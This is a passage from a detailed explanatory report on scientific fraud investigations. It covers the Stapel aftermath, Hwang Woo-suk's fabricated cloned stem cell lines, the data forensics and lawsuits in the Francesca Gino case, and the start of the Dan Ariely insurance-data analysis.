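Three junior researchers reported Stapel to the head of his department at Tilburg. The university suspended him soon afterwards, in early September 2011, and dismissed him shortly after that. He admitted to the rector that he had also committed fraud in Groningen. "I have failed as a scientist and researcher," he said in a public statement quoted in BITSS's *Diederick Stapel is accused of research fraud*.

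Drenth's committee found strong signs of fraud in two chapters of Stapel's doctoral thesis. Stapel returned his doctorate voluntarily, so the University of Amsterdam never had to decide whether it could revoke the degree. His former students kept their degrees because the committees concluded that they hadn't known about the fraud and weren't to blame for not knowing.

Tilburg and Groningen also filed criminal complaints, and prosecutors were still conducting a preliminary investigation when the final report appeared. By December 2015 journals had retracted 58 of Stapel's papers, according to a Retraction Watch headline in a list of coverage compiled by Stanford University. At least three of those papers were therefore not among the 55 in which the committees had established fraud.

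## The Seoul National University investigation of Hwang Woo-suk

Hwang claimed to have grown living cells, so Seoul National University could test the cells themselves, whereas the committees that investigated Schön and Stapel worked mainly from numerical data. The university announced its inquiry on 12 December 2005 and released its final report on 10 January 2006, finishing much faster than the Bell Labs or Stapel committees.

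### What Hwang claimed

Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos and can develop into almost any tissue. Researchers hoped to use them to repair damage such as spinal cord injuries, but a patient's immune system tends to reject cells from another person. Cells with the patient's own DNA should avoid this problem.

Cloning by nuclear transfer is one way to make such cells. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds the chromosomes, from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with one from a body cell. An electric pulse or a chemical then prompts the egg to develop, as *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* explains. After about six days, a surviving embryo becomes a blastocyst, a partly hollow ball of cells. The scientist takes out the inner cells and grows them in a dish. If they keep multiplying and can still form different tissues, they are a stem cell line. The line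 is patient-matched if the nucleus came from the patient.

Hwang and his colleagues reported the first human stem cell line from a cloned embryo in *Science* in March 2004. They said they had used 242 eggs from 16 volunteers to make 30 cloned embryos, one of which yielded a line called NT-1. They took nuclei from cumulus cells, which surround the egg in the ovary, and put each one into an egg from the same woman.

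Because the egg and the body cell came from the same woman, it was uncertain whether the stem cells were cloned. An egg sometimes starts to divide without fertilisation or cloning, which biologists call parthenogenesis, and the resulting cells also contain only that woman's DNA. Hwang's team acknowledged this possibility in the paper but called it unlikely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*.

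The second paper, which *Science* published online in May 2005 and in print in June, described 11 stem cell lines made with volunteers' eggs and skin cells from patients who had spinal cord injuries, diabetes or an immune disorder. Some of the patients were male, which seemed to settle whether the cells were cloned, because a woman's egg dividing on its own could not produce cells with a man's DNA. The method also looked far more efficient. Hwang claimed to have used 185 eggs, or about 17 for each line, compared with 242 for the single line in 2004.

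The main evidence in both papers was DNA fingerprinting. Human DNA contains short sequences that repeat, and the number of repeats at a given place varies from person to person. Fingerprinting measures the length of the DNA at several of these places and shows the lengths as peaks on a chart. A cloned line's peaks should be in the same positions as those of the person who supplied the nucleus.

### A television programme and an online message board

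On 1 June 2005 a former research associate of Hwang's contacted *PD Su-cheop*, an investigative programme on the South Korean network MBC. According to EBSCO, the tip concerned how Hwang had obtained eggs and technical problems that made patient-matched lines impossible. In October the programme's producer, Han Hak-soo, interviewed Kim Sun-jong, a biologist who had worked with Hwang. Kim admitted falsifying two photographs in the 2005 paper and said Hwang had instructed him to do it.

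The programme also obtained five samples of the supposedly patient-matched cells, along with tissue from the patients, and sent them to an independent laboratory. The DNA of one line did not match its patient. A mislabelled tube could have caused a single mismatch, so the result justified further tests but did not prove fabrication.

*Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* notes that the programme aired its first report on 22 November. Hwang's reputation was already suffering because of how the eggs had been obtained. Ten days earlier, his American co-author, Gerald Schatten of the University of Pittsburgh, had broken with him over the recruitment of donors. On 24 November Hwang admitted that he had knowingly used eggs from paid donors in the 2004 work.

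Much of the public nevertheless turned on the broadcaster. According to BioEdge, all the programme's sponsors cancelled their advertisements, and the network received many threatening calls and suspended the show on 7 December. It stayed off the air for more than a month. Yoon's *Scientist behind global stem cell scandal stripped of top honor* cites a January 2006 poll in which 70.6% of respondents still wanted Hwang to resume his research.

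By then other scientists had found problems in the published paper. Its online supplement contained four pairs of photographs that looked like duplicates but were labelled as different cell lines. Hwang told *Science* on 4 December that this was an unintentional error. BioWorld reported that the journal at first called it an "honest mistake". The journal later commissioned a review of its own handling of the papers. As with Schön's first pair of matching graphs, error was a reasonable explanation for a mix-up within one paper.

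Another duplicate was harder to excuse. Someone posted identical photographs from two papers on two Korean websites. Hwang's 2005 paper described the cells as cloned, while the paper in the journal *Biology of Reproduction* presented them as an ordinary line from a fertility-clinic embryo. California Healthline's *South Korean Scientist Allegedly Fabricated Stem Cell Research Results* traces the ordinary line to MizMedi, a Seoul hospital whose head, Roh Sung-il, had co-authored both papers.

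Much of this checking took place on the message board of the Biological Research Information Center, a state-backed website for biologists. Climate Audit's *Blogs and the Hwang Case* (2005) reproduces a report that credits young scientists there with a pivotal role in identifying the manipulations. An anonymous poster also pointed out that some cell lines' DNA fingerprints matched the patients' too perfectly, according to BioEd Online. Chong and Normile reported in *Science* that dozens of anonymous young researchers, who didn't know one another, worked with the media to uncover the fraud.

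Unlike the anonymous scientists, the journalists could question Hwang's former colleagues and have his cells tested. But viewers had to trust the programme's account of its findings, and many didn't. The scientists' evidence was in published photographs, which anyone could compare without trusting the broadcaster.

On the day the network suspended the show, thirty Seoul National University academics petitioned their president for an inquiry. Pincock's *Seoul University to investigate Hwang cells* reports that Hwang had asked for one too. Three days after the university announced its panel, Roh said on television that Hwang had told him there were no cloned stem cells.

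### What the university's panel found

The panel first examined the 11 lines in the 2005 paper. Its interim report, on 23 December, concluded that only two existed when Hwang's team submitted the paper in March. Of the other nine, contamination had reportedly destroyed four in January, the team hadn't yet confirmed that three were stem cell lines, and it had no records for the last two (McCook, *Hwang faked results, says panel*).

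The University of Pittsburgh, where Schatten worked, ran its own inquiry and interviewed former members of Hwang's laboratory. Its *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) summarises testimony from one of them, who described severe contamination of lines 4 to 7 on 9 January 2005 and said the group threw them away the next day. The team started six more lines between February and the end of March, but the witness thought this left too little time to establish patient-matched lines before submission.

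The same witness explained how lines that didn't exist could have matching DNA. He extracted the DNA for fingerprinting, and for each of lines 4 to 11 he received one tube labelled as the patient's cells and another labelled as the cloned line. He said that the two tubes were duplicates from the same source, presumably the patient, and that other members of the group knew this.

Splitting one person's cells between two tubes guarantees that the DNA peaks match, even if no cell was cloned. The fingerprinting laboratory measures only the DNA in each tube, so it can't tell whether the cells came from a patient's skin or from a stem cell culture. A match is evidence of cloning only if someone can vouch that one sample came from the patient and the other from the culture. In this case, the people who wanted a match controlled the samples' chain of custody.

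The published fingerprints still contained signs of the deception. According to testimony to the Pittsburgh investigators, some pairs were identical down to the background noise and so, like Schön's curves, must have come from a single source. In other pairs, the supposed clone and the patient didn't match at all.

The photographs had similar problems. The Pittsburgh witness said that Hwang had insisted on using images of cells from lines 2 and 3 to represent lines 4 to 11. The paper also claimed that seven lines had formed teratomas, tumours containing several kinds of tissue, which researchers use to test whether cells can develop into different types. Hwang and his co-authors reduced that number to three in a November 2005 correction, but the witness said the team had tested only two.

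Lines 2 and 3 existed, but they came from eggs fertilised by IVF, not from cloning. On 29 December, the panel announced that it could find no stem cells whose DNA matched the patients' (Cyranoski, 2005). Therefore, none of the paper's 11 patient-matched lines was genuine.

The claimed efficiency was also false. *Patterns of globalized reproduction* reports that, according to laboratory records, the team used at least 273 eggs for the 2005 work, not the 185 it claimed. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators believed the true number was more than 1,000. The team had no cloned lines, so dividing any of these numbers by the 11 lines it claimed would be meaningless.

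The panel's final report also undermined the 2004 paper, which many scientists had hoped would survive. It found that none of the cells or tissues supposedly derived from NT-1 matched the named donor, and confirmed that photographs in the paper showed cells from MizMedi. Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* quotes the panel as saying that the team had treated the first appearance of a colony of cells as a successful stem cell line and had no record of further tests to confirm it. *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006.

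### A real dog and an unfertilised egg

In August 2005 Hwang's team had also announced the first cloned dog, an Afghan hound called Snuppy. After the human work collapsed, sceptics wondered whether Snuppy was a twin of the dog he was supposedly cloned from, or whether someone had faked the DNA samples. The university panel tested Snuppy, and Elaine Ostrander and Heidi Parker of the US National Human Genome Research Institute tested him separately for the journal *Nature*.

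Ostrander and Parker compared two kinds of DNA. Most of an animal's DNA is in the nucleus, but a little is in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Nuclear transfer replaces the egg's nucleus but leaves most of the egg's mitochondria in place. A clone should therefore have the same nuclear DNA as the body cell donor and the same mitochondrial DNA as the egg donor.

| Samples compared | Nuclear DNA | Mitochondrial DNA |
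|---|---|---|
| A clone grown from another dog's egg, and the dog that supplied the nucleus | Same | Normally different |
| One dog's blood in two tubes | Same | Same |
| Twins from one split embryo, born years apart | Same | Same |
| Snuppy and Tai, the dog he supposedly came from | Same at all 16 places tested | 12 differences |

The results fit only the first row. Each dog's two inherited copies differed at half of the 16 places in the nuclear DNA, which made it unlikely that Snuppy and Tai were merely inbred relatives. Ostrander told Oransky that the researchers did everything twice and worked without knowing which sample was which.

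A mitochondrial DNA test could also have exposed the duplicate tubes in the human work, because both tubes held the patient's cells and would have matched. A genuine cloned line would normally have had different mitochondrial DNA from the patient, since the eggs supposedly came from volunteers.

The university panel also concluded that NT-1 was probably the result of parthenogenesis, which the 2004 paper had called unlikely. According to the panel, the team had failed to remove the egg's nucleus, and parthenogenesis started after the egg fused with a polar body, a tiny cell containing surplus chromosomes that an egg sheds as it matures.

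In 2007, *Recombination signatures distinguish embryonic stem cells* provided stronger evidence by comparing single-letter differences in DNA across the genome. A body cell has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and a clone inherits both unchanged. But as an egg forms, the paired chromosomes swap segments and then separate. An embryo that develops from the egg alone can therefore have long stretches where its two copies are identical, next to stretches where they differ. This pattern distinguishes parthenogenesis from cloning, and Scientific American reported that Hwang's cells had it.

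Hwang's team may thus have been the first to derive human stem cells by parthenogenesis, but its fake DNA fingerprints hid this. George Daley, who co-wrote the 2007 study, told Time that stem cell research might have been much further along if Hwang had reported the result in 2004. That is a guess about what other laboratories would have done, but the fabrication clearly gave researchers a reason to dismiss parthenogenesis, the correct explanation for the real cells, as well as adding a false result to the literature.

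### Hwang, Kim and the courts

The 2005 paper involved two deceptions. Someone presented two cell lines as 11, and someone passed off cells from fertilised eggs as the two cloned lines. The evidence about who was responsible is much better for one deception than for the other.

There is good evidence that Hwang directed the inflation of the cell line count from two to 11. Kim said he had altered photographs on Hwang's orders, and the Pittsburgh witness gave a similar account of the images. California Healthline's *Researcher Hwang Apologizes for Fabricated Stem Cell Evidence in Articles* reports that Hwang apologised in January 2006 but said he had been unaware of the fraud. In March he admitted ordering colleagues to falsify data for the 2005 paper. Kim's admission makes him a participant too, though he was following orders.

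It is less clear who put the IVF cells in place of lines 2 and 3. Hwang alleged that other researchers had maliciously switched his cells. Someone may have had the opportunity, because his laboratory made the early embryos at the university and then sent them to MizMedi. The Pittsburgh investigators noted that witnesses still vouched for lines 2 and 3, which suggests that at least some of the team believed the lines were genuine. But the investigators thought several members of the group had probably taken part in the misconduct or known about it.

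The Seoul panel considered the alleged switch outside its remit, according to the Taipei Times (2005), and South Korean prosecutors took up the question. But the panel pointed out that a switch could not explain the parthenogenetic line from 2004 or excuse the fabricated fingerprints. Even if a colleague had deceived Hwang about lines 2 and 3, he would still have known that his team didn't have the other nine.

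Prosecutors indicted Hwang in May 2006 for fraud, embezzlement and breaches of bioethics law, and also charged several collaborators. Cyranoski's *Woo Suk Hwang convicted, but not of fraud* reports that the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of embezzlement and the bioethics offences in October 2009 but acquitted him of fraud. The court sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for three.

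The acquittal did not vindicate Hwang's research. The same court found that he had partially fabricated his results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disgraced cloning scientist Hwang Woo-suk guilty of embezzlement*. Criminal fraud generally means deceiving someone to obtain money or property, whereas scientific fraud requires no financial gain.

In December 2010 an appeal court threw out one embezzlement charge, worth about $100,000, for lack of evidence. *Conviction of disgraced SKorean scientist upheld* (2010) reported that the court cut the sentence to 18 months, suspended for two years. Akst's *Hwang Convictions Upheld* reported that the Supreme Court made that sentence final in February 2014 and left the fraud acquittal in place. Hwang still maintained that a fellow researcher had deceived him, the Associated Press reported.

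The government first revoked Hwang's 2004 presidential science award in 2020, but the courts overturned the decision because officials hadn't given him a chance to respond. The government then held a hearing and revoked the award again in July 2026, according to Cho's *Disgraced stem cell researcher's presidential award revoked over fabricated work*. Hwang now runs a biotechnology research centre in Abu Dhabi, according to *Disgraced stem cell scientist Hwang Woo-suk loses Korean citizenship* (The Korea Times, 2026).

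## Data forensics and court records in the Francesca Gino case

In August 2023, Gino sued Harvard, the dean of its business school and the three researchers who write the blog Data Colada for $25 million (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*). The lawsuit made public a 1,288-page report by Harvard's investigators, and later a detailed record of files moving on and off her laptop. Anyone can now compare what Data Colada suspected from published data with what the investigators found in the original files. Gino denies misconduct, and no court has ruled on whether she committed it.

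### The four studies

In 2021 the Data Colada authors and a team of anonymous researchers examined several studies that Gino had co-authored. That autumn they sent Harvard Business School an 18-page report on the four with the strongest evidence of fraud. They published the evidence in June 2023 in a series of posts, beginning with Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023).

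One of the four studies was Study 1 in the 2012 paper on signing an honesty declaration at the top of a form. The journal had already retracted that paper because of faked data in a different experiment, at an insurance company. The second was in a 2014 paper by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, which suggested that dishonesty can lead to creativity. The third was in a 2015 paper, and the fourth was in a 2020 paper by Gino, Maryam Kouchaki and Tiziana Casciaro about whether professional networking makes people feel morally tainted.

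Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud* reports that Data Colada downloaded three of the four data files from the Open Science Framework, a public website where researchers share their materials, and that Gino supplied the fourth. Data Colada wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors had helped collect the data for these studies.

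### Out-of-order rows in the honesty study

Study 1 took place in 2010 at the University of North Carolina, where Gino then worked. Each of the 101 participants had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles, for $1 per correct answer. They counted their own correct answers and threw the worksheet away. They didn't know that each worksheet carried an identifier, which let the researchers look up the true score.

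Participants then filled in a mock tax form, reporting their earnings and the cost of travelling to the laboratory. The researchers reimbursed part of the travel costs, so participants could gain by exaggerating both figures. Some signed the form at the top, some at the bottom and some not at all.

The paper reported that 79% of those who signed at the bottom overstated their puzzle score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. The average travel claim was $9.62 in the first group and $5.27 in the second.

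The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, but eight rows in these two groups didn't fit. Participant 49 appeared twice, with identical personal details. Six other adjacent rows, where the two groups met, had participant numbers out of sequence. Simonsohn and colleagues knew of no way to sort the data into this order, so they concluded that someone had moved the rows or changed the numbers by hand.

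Carelessness could also have scrambled the spreadsheet, so the order alone proved little. But the eight rows also showed an enormous effect in the predicted direction. The usual test statistic for the difference in travel claims was 21.9, when about 2.4 would be statistically significant in so small a sample. The sleuths had singled out these rows only for their position, and accidental scrambling would not be expected to affect the rows that best support the hypothesis.

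They found more evidence inside the file. An Excel spreadsheet is a bundle of smaller files, one of which, called calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. Excel normally adds formulas to this list in the order someone enters them, and a formula keeps its place in the list if its row is later moved. For example, if every row has a formula and someone moves row 7 to row 12, Excel will still calculate that formula right after the one in row 6, so an investigator can tell where the row used to be.

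Row 70 of the Study 1 spreadsheet held participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, however, the row's formula came between those of participants 3 and 10, both in the no-signature group. Participant 7 would fit there in numerical order, so the row had probably started in that group. By the same method, the sleuths inferred that participant 12 had been moved from the bottom-signing group to the top-signing group, and that participants 51 and 52 had come from a gap between 50 and 53 in the no-signature group.

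Moving rows between groups can create an effect without changing any answers. In an invented example, two groups of 30 people both have an average travel claim of $7. Swapping three people who claimed $15 in one group with three who claimed nothing in the other changes the averages to $5.50 and $8.50, creating a $3 gap.

The calcChain evidence has limits. One of the six rows seems to have moved within its own group, which would not have affected the result, and the original position of another is hard to determine. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't explain every odd pattern in the list. CalcChain also doesn't record who moved a row or when.

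### Altered ratings in the networking study

In the 2020 study, the researchers randomly assigned 599 people to write about their hopes, their duties or what they had done the day before. Everyone then read a description of a networking event and rated how it made them feel on seven items, such as dirty, ashamed or inauthentic. The researchers averaged the seven ratings to measure "moral impurity". They predicted and reported the highest scores among people who had written about duties and the lowest among people who had written about hopes. Participants also described their feelings about the event in a few words of their own.

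Working only from the posted file, Data Colada suspected that someone had raised low scores in the duties group and lowered high scores in the hopes group. In the duties group, surprisingly few people had answered 1 to all seven items, while surprisingly many had answered all 2s or all 3s. In the hopes group, too many people had answered all 1s, and there were too few very high scores.

Harvard could check the posted file against the participants' answers because Gino's account on Qualtrics, the online survey service used for the study, still held a copy of them. Harvard hired a forensic firm to compare the two. The Qualtrics copy had no participant numbers, but participants had written short essays, so the firm could match each person by the text. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) used the firm's results to reconstruct the original data.

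The moral impurity ratings differed in 104 rows:

| Group | Rows changed | Change from the Qualtrics file to the posted file |
|---|---|---|
| Duties (predicted to score high) | 58 | All 1s became all 2s |
| Duties | 18 | All 1s became all 3s |
| Duties | 12 | Scores rose to even higher values |
| Hopes (predicted to score low) | 16 | High scores became very low ones |

Participant 200, in the hopes group, originally gave ratings of 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4, an average of about 4.1. In the posted file, the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1, an average of 2. Another 64 rows had changes only to answers about whether people intended to network, and these changes also favoured the authors' hypothesis.

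The changes are large enough to explain the whole result, and the predicted effect doesn't appear in the Qualtrics data. With about 200 people in each group, raising 58 scores in the duties group by one point and 18 by two points lifts that group's average by 0.47 points, before counting the other 12 changed scores. Cutting 16 scores in the hopes group could lower its average by as much as 0.48 points, if all of them fell from 7 to 1.

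Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he published this analysis, so he had a personal stake in being right. But he posted the data and code, and Data Colada had told Harvard which alterations it predicted before seeing the Qualtrics file.

The comparison also addressed an objection that the posted file could not rule out. Inattentive people sometimes give the same answer to every question, so an unusual batch of participants might produce too many 2s. But when two versions of the same person's answers differ, one must be wrong, and nobody needs to estimate how likely a pattern is. The dispute is then about which version is wrong and who changed it. Simonsohn and colleagues had recognised in 2023 that the Qualtrics files could either confirm their suspicions or show that they were misguided.

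### Gino's explanations

Gino suggested to Harvard that the posted file might be the genuine one. She suggested that someone with a grudge could have altered the data in her Qualtrics account after the paper came out, and that she might once have shared her login details with that person. Her lawsuit similarly claims that the Qualtrics data for this study were not the original data. But according to the forensic firm's report, Harvard said that Gino herself had identified the Qualtrics file as the raw data.

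Participants' written comments can be used to test Gino's suggestion that the posted file is genuine and an intruder altered the Qualtrics file. Participant 538 wrote that the event felt "dirty" and gave it 7 on every item in the Qualtrics file, but 1 on every item in the posted file. Participant 4 called the event "authentic" and gave it all 1s in the Qualtrics file, but the posted ratings are higher. If she is right, both participants gave ratings that contradicted their own comments, and the intruder then changed the ratings to match the comments.

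Data Colada had asked people to judge how positive or negative each participant's words were. In the 104 altered rows, worse ratings went with more negative words in the Qualtrics file but with more positive words in the posted file. In her lawsuit, Gino dismisses this kind of coding as too subjective to be useful. But subjective coding would add noise, which would weaken the relationship in both files rather than reverse it in one.

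This is strong evidence that the posted file is the altered one, but it doesn't identify who altered it. Gino also suggested that a research assistant had made an honest error while cleaning the data. Simmons replied that it is hard to explain 168 altered rows that so strongly helped the hypothesis as innocent mistakes. That is a good argument against an accident, but it doesn't rule out that someone other than Gino changed the data deliberately.

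Other records bear more directly on who was responsible. *Data Falsificada #5* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2026) describes a private Excel file that Harvard found on Gino's computer. The cells highlighted in grey in that file contain 0s, but the same cells contain 1s in the later, published file, and the changes favoured the study's hypotheses. Harvard's investigators named Gino as the author of the files.

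In a statement excerpted in *linkpost francesca v harvard*, Gino also argues that she had no motive, because the findings of one of the studies hold up even without the rows that Data Colada called suspicious. Replication Index's *Gino Colada Affair* (2023) quotes the same argument. That argument works only if Data Colada flagged every altered row. Sleuths working from a posted file may miss altered rows that don't look odd, and those would still have been in the data when Gino reran the analysis. In the same statement, she disputes that Harvard had the original data and says she hired her own forensic team.

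### The disputed spreadsheet

On 1 October 2023 Gino announced on her website that she had found the correct data for Study 1 of the honesty paper. She wrote that Harvard had used the wrong dataset, and that the right one was "100% consistent" with the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this file and put it on her laptop, and calls it the "Cover-Up File". She later took the announcement down but did not withdraw the claim.

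Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, summarises a forensic report on the file by Julian Ackert, an expert whom Harvard hired. Much of it concerns metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, such as when someone last saved it and under which username. Ackert's account covers two periods, 13 years apart:

| Date | Event, according to Harvard's expert |
|---|---|
| Friday 16 July 2010, 4:57 pm | A research assistant emails Gino the finished Study 1 data, with 98 participants |
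| Saturday 17 July 2010, 6:43 pm | Gino saves the file |
| Sunday 18 July 2010, 4:30 pm | Gino has emailed her co-authors results based on 101 participants and many changed values |
| 27 July 2010 | The assistant sends the Study 1 data again, still without the anomalies |
| Autumn 2021 | Harvard copies Gino's work laptop |
| 23 September 2023 | Someone copies the disputed file from a USB drive onto the laptop, replacing a file of the same name |
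| 2024 | Harvard copies the laptop again and finds the disputed file |

The 2010 emails are the best evidence about who altered Study 1. Based on their timeline, the data changed within 22 hours of Gino saving them, over a weekend. Ackert considered it implausible that the assistant had helped alter the data, because the assistant was still using the unaltered version nine days later.

The disputed file could undermine this timeline because it contains the altered data, yet the laptop's operating system dates it to 17 July 2010, the day Gino saved the assistant's file. If that date were genuine, the anomalies might already have been in the data she received.

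Excel recorded that the file was last saved on 23 September 2023, but the operating system's date is 13 years earlier. Saving a spreadsheet updates both dates. Copying it can make the operating system's date later than Excel's but not earlier, because a version must be saved before it can be copied. Ackert concluded that someone had set the operating system's date back by hand.

In a sworn statement, Gino denied that she or anyone acting for her had created a backdated file or overwritten data to destroy evidence. She called the spreadsheet "a genuine file" and said she found it around the summer of 2023 among materials from her old office.

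Part of the evidence fits Gino's account. If she found an old file, opened it and saved it, perhaps automatically, Excel would record a date in 2023, as Simonsohn acknowledges. She might also have carried the file to her work laptop on a USB drive. But saving it would also have updated the date recorded by the operating system, so her account still doesn't explain why that date is in 2010.

Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop is important because later changes to the laptop could not affect it. The copy contains a file with the same name and in the same folder as the later version, but with different contents. If Harvard had copied the laptop only in 2024, its expert, Ackert, would have found it much harder to show that the file had changed. However, Ackert is Harvard's witness, and the court has not yet decided whether he is right.

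Harvard also wants to question Benjamin Edelman, a former Harvard Business School professor who has advised Gino. According to Ackert, Gino shared the file with him. Edelman declined to answer, claiming attorney-client privilege.

### Sanctions and court rulings

Harvard put Gino on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in May 2025, a step that Pesquisa FAPESP's *Historic punishment* (2025) calls historic for the university. Her defamation claims had already failed, and The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that Judge Myong Joun dismissed those against Harvard in September 2024. Flaherty explains that the judge considered Gino a public figure, so she had to show that her accusers acted with malice, and she had not done so.

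On 2 November 2026 Joun granted Harvard summary judgment on all eight remaining claims. A judge can decide a claim this way, without a trial, when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. Gino had argued, among other things, that Harvard broke her contract and treated her worse because she is a woman. Joun found that the two male professors she compared herself to had faced materially different allegations.

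She had also complained that Harvard changed its misconduct procedure just as it began looking into her work. Chavez reports that the judge thought the timing deserved scrutiny but saw no proof that Harvard had designed the new policy to target her. He also thought Gino's claim that the dean had made a secret deal with Data Colada rested on a single piece of hearsay.

Later that month Gino asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Her lawyers argue that he deferred too much to Harvard's judgement, given that Harvard's own rules require "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct. That standard is stricter than the one the Bell Labs committee used, but less strict than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that the Stapel committees required.

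Another complaint is that some of the papers were too old to investigate. Harvard generally investigates only allegations about the previous six years. It received these allegations in 2021, and three of the four papers dated from 2012, 2014 and 2015. Its research integrity officer accepted the older allegations because Gino had cited the papers more recently. Gino says only the 2020 paper fell within the limit. She also says forensic experts for both sides disagreed with the timeline of computer files that Harvard used to reach its finding on that paper.

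These objections could matter a great deal to whether Harvard treated her fairly, but they have less bearing on whether the data are false. A time limit doesn't change the data in an old spreadsheet, and an error in the timeline for the 2020 paper would not by itself explain why its ratings differ from those on Qualtrics.

Gary Pisano, an associate dean at the business school until 2023, has advised Gino and submitted a declaration in support of her lawsuit. Bill Ackman, a billionaire and Harvard alumnus, has also backed her publicly.

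Harvard's defamation counterclaim over the disputed spreadsheet was still pending at the end of November 2026, as was its request that the court penalise Gino for allegedly destroying evidence. Chavez and Devine Guzmán report that the court expects to hear evidence before ruling on that request.

### A fifth paper

Eight days after the summary judgment, Data Colada alleged fraud in another paper, a 2011 study of leadership by Adam Grant, Gino and David Hofmann. They argued that extraverted leaders lose their advantage when employees are proactive. Grant, the first author, gave Data Colada two data files. One contained the published data and listed Gino as the file's author. Data Colada says someone altered the counts of T-shirts that participants folded.

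This time the sleuths got the files from a co-author, who had kept them for about 15 years, rather than from a public repository. If the sleuths are right, the earliest suspect paper in the case dates from 2011 rather than 2012, and about ten years passed before anyone reported a problem to Harvard.

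## Data forensics in the Dan Ariely case and the dispute over who altered the data

Ariely was the only author of the 2012 honesty paper who was in contact with the car insurance company that took part in one of the paper's experiments. The published data from that experiment were faked, but no public record establishes who faked them, and Ariely denies that he did. It is also unclear who altered the data in his 2002 deadlines paper, although more documents with dates survive from that work.

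### The insurance experiment

The company sent customers a form asking for the current odometer reading of each car on their policy, up to four. Customers had to sign a promise that the information was true. Some customers, chosen at random, received a form with the signature line at the top, and the rest received one with it at the bottom.

Low mileage can reduce a premium, so customers had a reason to underreport how far they drove, and nobody checked the odometers. The researchers calculated each car's mileage by subtracting an earlier reading in the company's records from the new one. The data covered 13,488 policies. Customers who signed at the top had apparently driven about 2,400 miles (10.3%) more than the others, which the researchers took as a sign of greater honesty.

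In 2020 the authors and other researchers published failed attempts to repeat the paper's laboratory findings, along with the insurance data. They had noticed that the two groups' earlier odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles, and wondered whether the random assignment had gone wrong. A team of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found much worse problems, which Data Colada published in August 2021.

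### Even mileages, missing round numbers and two fonts

The distances driven had an almost perfectly even spread from 0 to 50,000 miles. Dividing 13,488 customers evenly over that range puts about 270 in every 1,000-mile band. About 270 people would have driven less than 1,000 miles, about 270 between 12,000 and 13,000, and about 270 between 49,000 and 50,000. The counts that Data Colada gives for the first car on each policy, some of them for narrower or wider bands, fit this pattern:

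| Miles driven | Customers expected from an even spread | Customers in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 135 | 115 |
| 5,000–5,500 | 135 | 136 |
| 10,000–10,500 | 135 | 134 |
| 49,500–50,000 | 135 | 126 |
| 40,000–45,000 | 1,349 | 1,313 |
| 45,000–50,000 | 1,349 | 1,339 |
| Over 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

A count of 135 would typically vary by about 12 through chance, and a count of 1,349 by about 35, so none of these differences is surprising.

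In the insurance file, driving 40,000 miles was as common as driving 10,000. Real driving does not follow this pattern. In British government figures from 2010, also based on pairs of odometer readings, most people drove a moderate distance, and few drove very little or a great deal.

Nobody knows how much time passed between the two readings, and the gap varied from customer to customer. This makes it hard to predict the shape the distribution should have, but it doesn't explain why the figures stop suddenly at 50,000 miles, with the highest for the first car at 49,997. Someone who drives 14,000 miles a year passes 50,000 in just over three and a half years, and a heavy driver gets there much sooner.

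The authors did not report that they or the company had removed everyone above 50,000 miles, though either might have done so. Such a rule would have been strange, because it would have dropped a customer who drove slightly over 50,000 miles in three years but kept one who drove 49,998 in a single year.

A simpler explanation is that someone used a spreadsheet function to generate random whole numbers from 0 to 50,000 and added them to the earlier readings. Such numbers average 25,000, which is about the average distance the authors reported. They had remarked that this was twice what a typical American drives in a year.

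The last digits of the new readings also look random. Customers wrote the readings by hand, and some would have copied the odometer exactly while others estimated. The earlier readings contain many multiples of 100 and 1,000, but the new ones contain no more than chance would produce. For multiples of 1,000, chance would produce about 13 among the 13,488 first cars. Adding random numbers to the earlier readings would remove the excess of round numbers in this way.

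The earlier readings for the first car are also suspicious, because exactly 6,744 are in the font Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Each Calibri row seems to have a near-copy in Cambria with slightly higher mileages. In an invented example, a Calibri row with two cars at 42,000 and 81,500 miles would have a Cambria counterpart at 42,613 and 81,874.

Each of the 22 customers with four cars in the Calibri rows had a counterpart in the Cambria rows whose odometer reading for every car was higher by less than 1,000 miles. Round numbers were common in the Calibri rows but not in the Cambria ones. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to hide the copying. They also ran a million simulations that split the data into two halves as similar as possible, and none produced halves as alike as the Calibri and Cambria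 rows.

Together these patterns leave no serious doubt that the data are false, but they don't fully explain the published result. If someone had drawn random distances in the same way for every customer, the two groups' averages would typically have differed by about 250 miles, not 2,400. So someone must also have adjusted the numbers or the group labels, and Data Colada could not work out how.

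### Who held the insurance file

Because only Ariely dealt with the insurer, Data Colada saw three possible sources of the fabricated data: Ariely himself, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurer.

Ariely says the false data came from the company. Carrier Management quotes his August 2021 statement that the data "were collected, entered, merged and anonymized by the company" before it sent them to him. He wrote that he had suspected nothing and had not tested the file for irregularities. He told BuzzFeed News that he had stayed away from the details to protect customers' privacy.

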